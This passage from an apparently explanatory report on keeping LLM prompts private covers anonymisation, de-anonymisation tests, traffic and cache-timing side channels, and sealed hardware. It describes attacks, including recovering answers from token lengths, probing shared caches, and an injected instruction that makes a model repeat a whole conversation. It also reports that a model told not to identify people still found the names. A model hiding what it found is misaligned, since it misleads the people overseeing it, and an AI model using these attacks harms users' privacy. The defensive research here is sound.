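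More natural replacements can also hide details. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) suggests replacing a date with "recently" and an age with "middle-aged". Nora's prompt could then begin: "I'm [PERSON_1], middle-aged, the only vet on [PLACE_1]. [PERSON_2] at [ORG_1] recently started me on sertraline." The provider no longer sees the island's name, but it could look for islands with only one vet. It also still sees Nora's remark about leaning on a gate.

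False details protect people better but can make the answer worse. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, which reduced the average identification rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models still identified the right person, treating the contradictions as transcription errors. In a medical prompt, a false age or drug could lead to dangerous advice, so Nora should change only facts that don't affect the answer.

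### Rewriting the prompt with a local model

A model on the user's own computer can remove revealing facts and personal style at the same time. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several ways to do this on 53 real interviews that earlier attacks had linked to specific people. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again.

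| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal traits | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

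AURA works as follows:

1. A model with web search lists the facts that could identify the writer.
2. A second model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those facts, which shows which passages are risky.
3. It goes back to the original and writes several possible replacements for those passages only.
4. Other models check what each version still reveals and how much useful information it has lost. The software picks the least revealing version.

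A user like Nora would have to change the first step, because in the tests it exposed the original text to an online model. She could use a local model instead, but its web searches might also reveal clues. The rewriting worked well with Qwen3.5-27B, which people can run on their own hardware. The last column measures information useful to researchers studying the interviews, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting would worsen a chatbot's answers.

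The rewriter in *Need to Know* (2026) distinguishes the details a task needs from those it doesn't. Such a rewriter might turn Nora's question into "An adult who takes sertraline and ibuprofen has started to bruise easily. Could the medicines be the cause?" Many people could have sent this, but if Nora has asked about sertraline and back pain under her own account, the provider might still connect it to her.

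### Sending only part of the task

A local model can also withhold the private facts and request only the help it needs from the closed model. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model writes a less revealing question, then adapts the closed model's answer to the original question. The best version maintained answer quality for 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private details.

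For Nora, the local model could send the provider the question "Can antidepressants and painkillers together cause bruising, and which symptoms need urgent care?" It would then apply the answer to her age, dose and start date. The provider would learn only that someone, perhaps a pharmacy student, is interested in the subject. But a small local model might misapply the advice.

The choice of local model strongly affects both answer quality and privacy. When Li, Yu and Hirschberg adjusted PAPILLON's instructions to improve answers and make users harder to single out, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 67.4 out of 100 for quality and leaked 11.0% of explicit identifiers. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.8 but leaked 35.8%. The adjustment didn't penalise leaks directly, so it could improve answers by sending more private details.

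The two models can also write an answer together. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports a test on questions that came with private medical background. A large cloud model without the background scored 38.7% and a small local model with it scored 50.1%, but together they scored 66.4%. However, the cloud model receives the text of the answer, which can reveal some of the private background.

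The firm could use a similar division of work for its draft merger agreement. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes an earlier system, Minions, in which the closed model breaks a task into simple steps and a local model carries them out on the full document. The firm could ask the closed model for a checklist for reviewing merger agreements and have its local model apply it to the draft. The provider would learn that someone is reviewing a merger, but wouldn't see the parties or the terms. The quality of the review would depend heavily on the local model.

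### Testing a defence

To find out whether a defence works, its developers can try to identify people despite it:

1. Collect prompts from volunteers, and set aside older ones as the history that the attacker knows.
2. Apply the defence to the newer prompts.
3. Give a strong current model the defended prompts and the histories of 100 people, then 1,000, then 10,000. Let it name an author or decline to guess.
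4. Include some authors whose history is not in the pool.
5. Repeat the attack on the original prompts for comparison.

For each pool size, the developers should report three rates. *t* is the share of authors in the pool whom the attacker names correctly, *m* is the share of them for whom it names someone else, and *f* is the share of authors outside the pool for whom it names anyone at all. If *p* is the share of all authors who are in the pool, Lermen and colleagues show that the share of correct guesses is

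*pt* / (*pt* + *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For example, suppose *t* is 40%, *m* is 5% and *f* is 2%. If 100 of 1,000 authors are in the pool, the attacker names 40 people correctly and 23 wrongly, so 63% of its guesses are right. If 500 are in the pool, it names 200 correctly and 35 wrongly, and 85% are right. A defence can therefore look better or worse depending on how many authors are in the pool, even if the three rates stay the same.

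The developers should also measure answer quality. *Need to Know* compares the defended answers with answers from a closed model that sees the full prompt and answers from the local model alone. If the defended answers are no better than the local model's, the user has no reason to query the closed model.

A model that refuses to name someone may still have identified them. When Wen and Li told models not to identify people, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, but its searches had found the right name for 62% of the interviews. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

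They should also repeat the test when stronger models come out, because a provider that stores prompts can run newer models on them later. Using web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 original interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%.

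## What length, timing and caching reveal

Rewriting a prompt changes what the provider reads, and proxies and anonymous payment hide who sent it, but none of these methods hides how long the messages are or when they travel. Observers who can't read the messages can still learn from their length and timing. Such an observer might run a café's wifi or the relay in Oblivious HTTP, or have an account on the same server as the user.

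### How an answer leaves a pattern

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and chatbots usually stream it, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption between browsers and servers, adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer piece makes a longer encrypted message.

Suppose a chatbot answers Nora's question with "Yes, it could be the tablets." It sends each token separately with 102 bytes of fixed overhead, the amount *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found on DeepSeek's chat site.

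| Token | Characters, with any leading space | Message size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 105 |
| , | 1 | 103 |
| it | 3 | 105 |
| could | 6 | 108 |
| be | 3 | 105 |
| the | 4 | 106 |
| tablets | 8 | 110 |
| . | 1 | 103 |

The observer can measure the overhead by using the chatbot themselves. They subtract 102 from each size and get 3, 1, 3, 6, 3, 4, 8, 1. The 1s are almost certainly punctuation, because a word's token normally includes the space before it, so even "a" has two characters.

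These lengths don't determine the words, since "Yes, it could be the weather" fits them equally well. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English nouns can fill the gaps in nearly 800,000 ways.

### Rebuilding answers

Weiss and colleagues trained language models to choose between such possibilities. One model used the lengths in an answer's first segment, roughly a sentence, to guess its text. A second did the same for each later segment, using the previous guess as context. Both had learned the assistant's stock phrases from a large collection of GPT-4 answers.

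On 10,000 new answers, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of opening segments and 38.0% of whole answers. The standard for success was lenient, and one guess passed with "weight loss and inflammation" where the real answer had "mental focus and productivity". By a stricter measure of similarity, the attack succeeded on 28.9% of openings and 5.5% of whole answers. On real traffic from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, it recovered the topic of only 17.7% of openings.

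Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of text to each message. Zhang and colleagues report that by late 2025, the chat sites for GPT, Claude and Gemini were padding messages and grouping tokens.

Many companies build their own chat sites on a provider's API, and these sites often pass tokens on one at a time even if the API groups or pads them. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten topics a medical question was about. It was right 73.0% of the time with traffic from GPT-4o's API and 92.0% with traffic from a website built on that API. A proxy could also undo a provider's protection by passing tokens on one at a time. The questions came from structured datasets, so everyday conversations would probably be harder to classify.

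### Recognising a topic

An internet provider doesn't need to reconstruct any text to learn who is asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this at Microsoft with questions about whether money laundering is legal. They sent 100 phrasings of the question 100 times each to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from these recordings and tested them on phrasings left out of training.

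A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

They also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier could catch a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. This projection is fragile because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to measure a very low false-alarm rate reliably. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 unrelated conversations, only about one in six of its alarms would be right.

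OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Other providers declined or didn't respond.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). Using only the answers' traffic, a classifier sorted new prompts into six categories, such as code, mathematics and summaries, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Another classifier used all the traffic and identified the model 95.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the traffic at the start of its route, where there is little network noise, and the classifiers only had to choose from a known list. The categories also call for different kinds of answers, so the prompt result doesn't show that an observer could tell a question about sertraline from one about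 ibuprofen.

Some servers use speculative decoding, which creates another pattern. A fast method guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and keeps the correct ones, so predictable text arrives in bigger groups. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how an observer can use these groups to recognise a prompt from a known set. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reports results for 50 possible prompts. When the model's answers varied little, the attack was right at least 77.6% of the time for all four versions of speculative decoding. With more random answers, accuracy for one version fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

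### Testing what another user sent

Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt. Many servers save this work and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which is known as prefix caching. vLLM, a popular program for running models, divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and hashes each block together with the previous hash:

*h<sub>j</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, block *j*).

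A saved block can therefore be reused only if everything before it matches too. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a cache that builds these hashes from the text alone will reuse a block no matter who sends the matching text.

Suppose a competitor uses the same server as the firm and knows the template for its merger agreements:

1. The firm sends its draft.
2. The competitor sends the start of the template with a guess at the parties' names.
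3. The competitor measures how long the first token takes to arrive.
4. If it arrives sooner than for new text of the same length, the guess is probably right.

The competitor can then guess the next block. Each guess also enters the cache, so even a wrong one would get a fast response the second time.

OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes a test of this flaw, officially numbered CVE-2025-46570. It reports how well delays separate prompts that match the cache from prompts that don't, using a measure called AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching prompt starts sooner than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three matching prompts take 80, 90 and 100 milliseconds and three non-matching prompts take 95, 110 and 120, the matching prompt is faster in eight of the nine possible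 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

The AUC rose from 0.571, little better than guessing, with one matching token to 0.99 with eight. The test used one graphics processor and blocks of only two tokens. With blocks of 16, the competitor would have to guess 16 tokens at once. On a busy server, other people's requests would also make the delays noisier.

vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0, in May 2025. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a request can now include a salt, a value that enters the hash of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt share saved work. The salt is optional, so installing the update isn't enough. On one hosted service, Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* says, requests with identical beginnings may share a cache by default.

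*Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate caches for different organisations or workspaces. But if a proxy sends everyone's queries through one account, the provider treats the proxy's users as one organisation, and they may be able to test guesses about each other's prompts.

### Linking calls that were paid for anonymously

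omarespejel, who found the linking flaw in Crapis and Buterin's second version, also warned that a provider could link calls without using the payment at all. The server can record how long each answer is, how soon it starts and how long it takes. With speculative decoding, it can also record how many guessed tokens the large model accepts, which varies with the subject and the kind of task. A program that groups similar records might then collect one person's calls, especially if that person always sends unusually long coding tasks.

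omarespejel inferred this from research on Tor and didn't measure it. In that research, an attack called DeepCorr matched traffic with about 96% accuracy. But DeepCorr compares two recordings of the same connection, one from each end of Tor. A provider would have to match separate queries that have no traffic in common, so the 96% can't be carried over. There seems to be no published test of this attack on language model queries. Pham and colleagues linked conversations by their text.

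Length and timing matter most when the operator can't read the prompts or answers, since a provider that reads prompts probably learns more from the text. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) put a proxy's forwarding code inside a trusted execution environment. They acknowledge that without padding, the proxy's operator still sees the length and timing of each request and answer, even if nobody physically attacks the chip.

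A cache can link calls more directly. If the firm pays for two calls anonymously but begins both with the same confidential draft, the second call reuses work saved from the first, so the server's operator can connect the two without studying either text.

### Padding and batching

Padding adds meaningless data to messages. If a chatbot padded every message in Nora's answer to 128 bytes, the messages would all look the same size and total 1,024 bytes instead of 845, about 21% more. An observer would still see eight messages and the gaps between them. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount instead, which disguises a single word but partly averages out over a long answer.

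Batching sends several tokens together. Providers can also inject fake messages between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured how much each defence lowered their classifier's score for GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

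Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) says that padding on the company's own cloud service reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. The projections for rare topics partly support this, even though the attack still scored 92.9% with padding. In the main experiment, a model with a similar score, 93.4%, had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations. However, someone looking for a common topic would have far fewer false alarms.

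Batching worked better for most other models than for GPT-4o mini. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, the typical gap between messages was 19 to 52 milliseconds, so a group of five tokens would arrive every 0.1 to 0.26 seconds, a delay users would hardly notice. Sending the whole answer at once hides everything except its total length and the time it took, but at those speeds the user would wait 10 to 26 seconds for 500 tokens. The 2024 version of Oblivious HTTP works this way, while the extension that allows streaming lets the relay see the pattern of messages again.

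To test padding and batching:

1. Record the encrypted traffic on the user's own connection, because a website or proxy may have undone the provider's protection.
2. For padding, ask the model to repeat a very short word 100 times, then a longer one. If the average message size differs, the padding still reveals length.
3. For batching, compare the number of messages with the number of tokens in the answer.
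4. Train a classifier on one sensitive topic and thousands of unrelated questions. Test it on new phrasings, with and without the defence.

### Separate caches

Giving each user a different salt prevents users from testing each other's prompts, but it makes the server repeat work. If 100 people send the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, a server with a shared cache can process them once, while one with separate caches has to process a million tokens. Users also lose the discount that many providers give for cached text.

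An operator that chooses the salt can still test guesses against a user's cache. Verma and Servan-Schreiber's company, Tinfoil, therefore has the user's software create a secret and encrypt it for a trusted execution environment, which uses the secret to separate the caches. Keeping the same secret for several sessions lets a coding agent reuse its cached project instructions, while changing it every session allows less reuse. An ordinary provider that can see the salt could use a lasting one to link a user's anonymous calls, so the patient should change it every session.

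To test whether two users share a cache:

1. Send a long random text from the first account and then again from the same account. The second reply should start sooner. If it doesn't, the test can't detect caching, perhaps because the requests reached different machines.
2. Send a new random text from the first account, then the same text from the second account.
3. Send another new text of the same length from the second account, for comparison.
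4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times with fresh texts and calculate the AUC. A result near 0.5 suggests that the caches are separate, and a result near 1 shows that they aren't.

### Fixed delay classes

A server could also release complete answers only after 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds. An answer that took 11 seconds would arrive after 20, as would any other that took between 10 and 20. Each delay is twice the one before, so users whose answers take more than five seconds would wait at most about twice as long as necessary. Mix networks also delay messages, but they shuffle them with other people's as well.

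Delaying an answer hides nothing from a provider that knows when the model finished. omarespejel therefore suggests combining fixed price classes with padded outputs, so that every call in a class uses about the same resources.

*Mirage* (2026) uses delays only against people testing a shared cache. When many requests start the same way and then diverge, the server delays their first tokens to match the 97th percentile of uncached response times. Methods that added less delay by imitating the normal spread of uncached times left differences that an attacker could still use. Ordinary users avoid the delay and keep the benefits of a shared cache, but the defence depends on the server recognising an attack.

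To test delay classes:

1. Choose short and long tasks that belong in the same class.
2. Send each at least 100 times, at both busy and quiet hours, and record the total size and the times of the first and last messages.
3. Calculate the AUC between the short and long tasks for each measurement. Values far from 0.5 in either direction mean the class still reveals which task it was.
4. Count the answers that missed their release time, because those stand out from the rest.

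## Running the proxy or the model in sealed hardware

Padding, separate caches and delays stop outsiders from learning about a prompt, but they don't help against an operator who can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the operator from reading it. The processor encrypts the memory of one program or virtual machine, so even the host's operating system can't read that memory.

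If the proxy runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), its operator can't read the prompts it forwards, but the model provider still can. Running the model in a TEE can also keep the provider's staff from reading them. Both designs depend on attestation, which lets the user's software check what code is running before it sends anything.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose the firm wants to send its draft merger agreement to a sealed server:

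1. The operator publishes the server's source code and the measurement, a hash of the finished software.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each component as it loads, together with the previous result: *m<sub>i</sub>* = H(*m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, component *i*). A change to any component changes the final value.
3. The program inside the TEE makes a key pair. The private key never leaves the sealed memory.
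4. The firm's software sends the server a new random number.
5. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the program's public key. The chip's maker vouches for the signing key.
6. The firm's software checks the signature and the random number, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with the published one.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the draft so that only the holder of the program's private key can read it.

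Each check prevents a different attack by the operator. Without the random number, the operator could replay an attestation from before it changed the software. If the signed document left out the public key, the operator could pass on a genuine attestation from a sealed machine but give the firm a different key to encrypt with. If debugging were on, the operator could read the sealed machine's memory.

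Large models also need GPUs, chips that do most of the calculation and have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to use a GPU that has its own TEE. The GPU can hold the decryption key, so the main processor only passes on encrypted data. Or the main processor can decrypt the prompt inside its own TEE and encrypt it again for the GPU, in which case the user needs evidence about both chips. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls stop the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators from reading it.

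### A sealed proxy

Most of a proxy's software doesn't need access to prompts, so AEGIS, a system by Xie and colleagues, seals only the part that does. Its TEE contains just the code that decrypts a request, passes it to the provider unchanged and returns the answer. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the ordinary server. A small program on the user's computer checks the attestation and sends nothing if any check fails. With some other sealed gateways, users can verify the gateway only after sending a prompt, when the operator may already have it.

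The ordinary server selects which provider the sealed code uses, but only from a list inside the measured software. It can't supply an address, so the operator can't redirect prompts to its own machine.

Xie and colleagues assume that the operator is malicious and controls everything outside the TEE, but that the provider and the chip are honest. They define confidentiality with a guessing game in which the user's software sends one of two prompts, chosen at random, and the operator guesses which. The system is secure if the operator's chance of being right is at most negligibly above one half. The two prompts have to match in everything the operator can observe, such as length and timing. AEGIS would therefore hide whether Nora asked "Is it the tablets?" or "Is it the weather?", as long as the answers also look alike from outside, but it wouldn't hide that her question was short.

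In tests, four attacks worked on an ordinary proxy but failed on AEGIS. The attacker rewrote a command meant for the user's computer, replaced a software package with a malicious one of a similar name, made such changes only when a trigger appeared, and searched prompts for passwords.

AEGIS added little delay. With a local stand-in for the provider, a small request took a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer than without a proxy. The same forwarding code outside a TEE added 3.7 milliseconds, so the TEE accounted for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The added delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, because the proxy has to encrypt and copy every byte. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. In 100 streamed answers from a real provider, the first token arrived a median of 19.5 milliseconds later than without AEGIS.

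The operator still learns which customer sent each request, which provider answered it and how many tokens it used. The provider reads the text but sees only the operator's account. This splits the information much as Oblivious HTTP does, but requires no changes from the provider. The two companies could still match their records by timing. This arrangement may be enough protection for the patient, but the provider can still read the firm's draft, even though the operator no longer can.

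OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a service that puts an Oblivious HTTP relay in front of a sealed gateway to hide the user's network address from the gateway too.

Portcullis, a sealed proxy from 2025 described by Xie and colleagues, also tries to protect users from the provider. It masks sensitive details in the prompt and restores them in the answer, like the placeholder systems that run on a user's own device. The provider can still read anything that isn't masked. AEGIS deliberately leaves the text unchanged, because rewriting it can break the commands that coding agents depend on.

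### A sealed model server

The provider can read the prompt unless the model itself runs in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the model's owner, the user and the cloud company that runs the machines. The user wants to keep the prompt secret from the other two parties, and the owner wants the same for the weights. The owner can encrypt the weights and have a key service release the key only to a machine with the right attestation.

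*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that someone trying to steal a model's weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' prompts. This gives AI companies their own reason to build sealed servers.

With a closed model, however, the provider usually writes the code that runs inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's ability to audit this code as optional. If users can't audit it, the TEE can still keep the cloud company out, but they have to trust the provider not to write code that saves prompts. Users' privacy therefore depends on who can inspect the code as well as on whether the server has a TEE. A provider could publish the code and still keep the weights secret, because the server loads them separately.

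### Which closed models are available

OpenAI's version is called Private Inference. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company introduced it on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. It is an alpha version with a preview of the API. Other companies can register their interest, but OpenAI hasn't said when it will be generally available. The company also hasn't announced a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026). A companion system checks for misuse without storing customers' data.

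Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and doesn't describe a product. In September, Anthropic announced a different protection for businesses, which 凤凰网 reports stores data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys. That gives the customer control over stored data, which isn't the same as hiding a prompt from Anthropic while Claude processes it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run its own models on its own chips. In *The future of Siri*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes an expanded version that will use Google's Gemini models. His impression is that Apple will rely mainly on sealed servers in Google's data centres and add its own controls over which models run there, though he finds the details vague. Google also has its own system, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for some features on its Pixel phones.

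*OpenPcc* (2026) criticises both companies' systems for relying on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems, which stops other companies from adopting them. It also argues that both have design flaws that could undermine users' privacy.

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask Meta AI about their messages. In *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, Meta promises that nobody without authorisation can add, remove or change code in the TEE. Meta still decides what code to authorise, so outsiders need to see that code.

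Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil sell access to sealed servers more widely, but mostly for open models such as GLM and Qwen.

| Service | Models | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI's leading models | A small group of business customers |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's models, and Gemini under the expanded plan | Owners of Apple devices, through Apple's own features |
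| Google's Private AI Compute | Gemini | Owners of some Pixel phones, through Google's own features |
| Meta's Private Processing | Meta AI | WhatsApp users |
| Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil | Mostly open models | API customers |

The firm could apply to join OpenAI's test. The evaluator would have more trouble, because a phone feature doesn't let anyone send a model thousands of test questions with settings of their choice.

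A sealed server can also limit what a court can obtain, because the provider has no readable prompts to hand over. The provider may still have records of when the patient used the service. A court or government might also order the provider to install software that saves prompts. Installing it would change the server's measurement, so the user's software would refuse to connect unless it accepts updates automatically.

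### How much sealing slows a model

Sealing mainly slows the transfer of data between the main processor and the GPU, because the chips have to encrypt it. Once the data is in the GPU's protected memory, the model runs at nearly its normal speed. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 GPU, Phala measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical queries and close to zero for the largest models and longest prompts it tried. Larger models lose less because they spend more time calculating for each byte they transfer.

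Phala sells sealed servers, so it has an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Its benchmark also doesn't show how much sealing would slow a leading closed model, which may run on dozens of GPUs that constantly exchange data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper doesn't cover the security of those connections. A provider that offers a sealed version of its model should publish the delay before the first token and the tokens per second, with and without sealing, on the same number of GPUs.

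### Attacks on the chip

TEEs mainly protect against malicious software, and someone who can open the machine can attack the hardware instead. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data that passes through.

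The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address in the same way. An observer can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. The researchers watched these repetitions while an Intel processor signed a message, and used them to work out its secret attestation key. An attacker with that key can forge attestations for an ordinary, unsealed machine. The firm's software would find a valid signature, the right random number and the expected measurement, and would then send its draft to a machine the attacker can read.

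Another attack from the same autumn, Battering RAM, used a $50 device against Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. Both companies say their TEEs aren't designed to stop such physical attacks. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their analysis. However, a RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite requires physical protection for TEEs that hold the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

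Security therefore depends partly on who has physical access to the servers. AEGIS runs on Amazon's machines, so a malicious proxy operator who rents one can't attach anything to its memory, but the user has to trust Amazon. A small hosting company that owns its servers could carry out the attack itself. Attestation alone doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre.

### Code that nobody inspected

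A valid attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program could return the right answer and also write the prompt to a log outside the TEE.

Miller describes how an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE between 6 and 8 November 2026. NEAR AI runs its models with a program called SGLang, which has a control address for loading new weights. Data sent to this address can end up running as code, so an administrator is supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request through. The hardware worked correctly, but the software it protected was vulnerable.

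A volunteer review had nearly prevented this. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has checked every software image the company has released since July. In August it noted that the control addresses had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It missed both the address that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kang's team audited six sealed AI systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Verification could succeed even when the server was running a different model from the one the user had approved. It could also succeed without evidence that the attested processor and the attested GPU had worked on the same request, so an operator might show the user's software a sealed GPU and do the work on a different one.

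### Unsealed machines around the sealed one

A prompt may pass through several machines, and any unsealed machine that can decrypt it can expose it. Phala was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed after Dragos detected thefts by planting secrets. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems in which customers' traffic passed through software in this mode.

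Miller estimates that hosts with TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of the three removed hosts had a TEE. Three hosts are too few to show that sealed hosts are less secure than others. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

Venice, which resells access to sealed models, had a problem with its encryption. A user's software encrypts the prompt for the sealed machine and includes a public key for encrypting the answer. That key is sent unencrypted, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. KTibow, a security researcher, pointed out that an insider or intruder at Venice could replace the user's key with their own and read the answer. They could also read the prompts by adding an instruction to repeat the whole conversation.

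Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw. Oblivious HTTP doesn't have it, because both sides derive the key for the answer from the secret that protects the request.

### Public builds, logs and audits

Three practices make such flaws easier to find. The first is to make builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets identical software and therefore the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, a user can see the hash of the software a server runs but can't tell which source code produced it.

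The second is a public log that the operator can add to but can't otherwise change. With AEGIS, the user's software accepts a new version only if it appears in the log and the log still contains everything it did at the last check. This makes it hard for the operator to secretly give one customer a special version, because the operator would have to publish it. Outside monitors compare copies of the log in case the operator shows different users different ones. If a service also logs its attestations, auditors can check later what it was running on a given day.

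The third is an audit, which is easier if the sealed program is small. The forwarding code in AEGIS has 851 lines, or 1,236 by a broader count. The same count gives 10,434 for OpenGradient's gateway, which does more inside its TEE. Xie and colleagues planted ten security flaws in AEGIS, one at a time, and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The agents might do worse on real flaws, which are often spread over several programs, as at NEAR AI.

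Miller knows of only one professional audit that covers these smaller companies' software: in 2025, zkSecurity audited dstack, a set of tools that both NEAR AI and Phala use. He also found no private inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software.

Updates make all three practices harder to keep up. If the user's software accepts any version the operator signs, the user has to trust the operator again. If it accepts only versions that someone has checked, every update must be checked before customers can use it. AEGIS keeps most features outside the TEE, so the operator can change billing or add an account without changing the measurement. A model server has much more sealed code and would probably need new checks more often.

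A customer can test a sealed service as follows:

1. Find out where the encryption ends. It should end inside the TEE, not at a gateway in front of it.
2. Run the attestation check on the customer's own computer. Phala's *Private Inference* describes software that does this, but it compares the server's software with an approved version only if the customer has specified one.
3. Change one character of the expected measurement. The software should refuse to send the prompt.
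4. Build the software from its source code and compare the measurement with the server's.
5. List every machine that can read the prompt, including the GPUs, and check that each has its own attestation, tied to the same session.

### Proving that a server keeps nothing

A formal proof covers every case that its mathematical model describes, including rare ones that an audit can miss. Kang's group at the University of Illinois has built two systems that use such proofs to show that a sealed server doesn't keep data. The user's software uses attestation to check that the server is running the exact program the proof covers.

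The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Kang's group proved that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes only through the encrypted connection of the user who asked.

This property also rules out leaks that don't involve ordinary memory errors. A model keeps intermediate results in memory while it writes an answer. If the server reuses that memory without clearing it, the patient's question could influence the next customer's answer, even though the program never reads outside its own memory. Under Verity's proof, the next customer's answer can't depend on what the patient asked. Kang's group also verified the rules for reusing private memory.

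The second system, Bastion, applies to existing software. Kang's group and Intrinsic Technologies worked with an unmodified copy of llama2.c, a small open-source program for running Llama 2 models. They proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights arranged like those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so a provider could use this kind of proof while keeping its weights secret.

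Both models are tiny compared with the leading closed ones, and llama2.c is far simpler than SGLang or the software large providers use to serve thousands of customers at once. Each proof covers only the properties it states. With Bastion, the program that receives the private channel's output must also handle it safely. Neither proof would help if an attacker forged the attestation with a key obtained through a physical attack, because the user's software would be connected to a different program.

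### When an assistant acts on private data

Green thinks private inference probably keeps the provider from reading prompts. He worries about assistants that do more than answer questions. His example is an assistant that arranges a business dinner for six people. It reads its owner's messages to find out when everyone is free and what they eat. The messages reveal that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan pepper, and also that he is having an affair.

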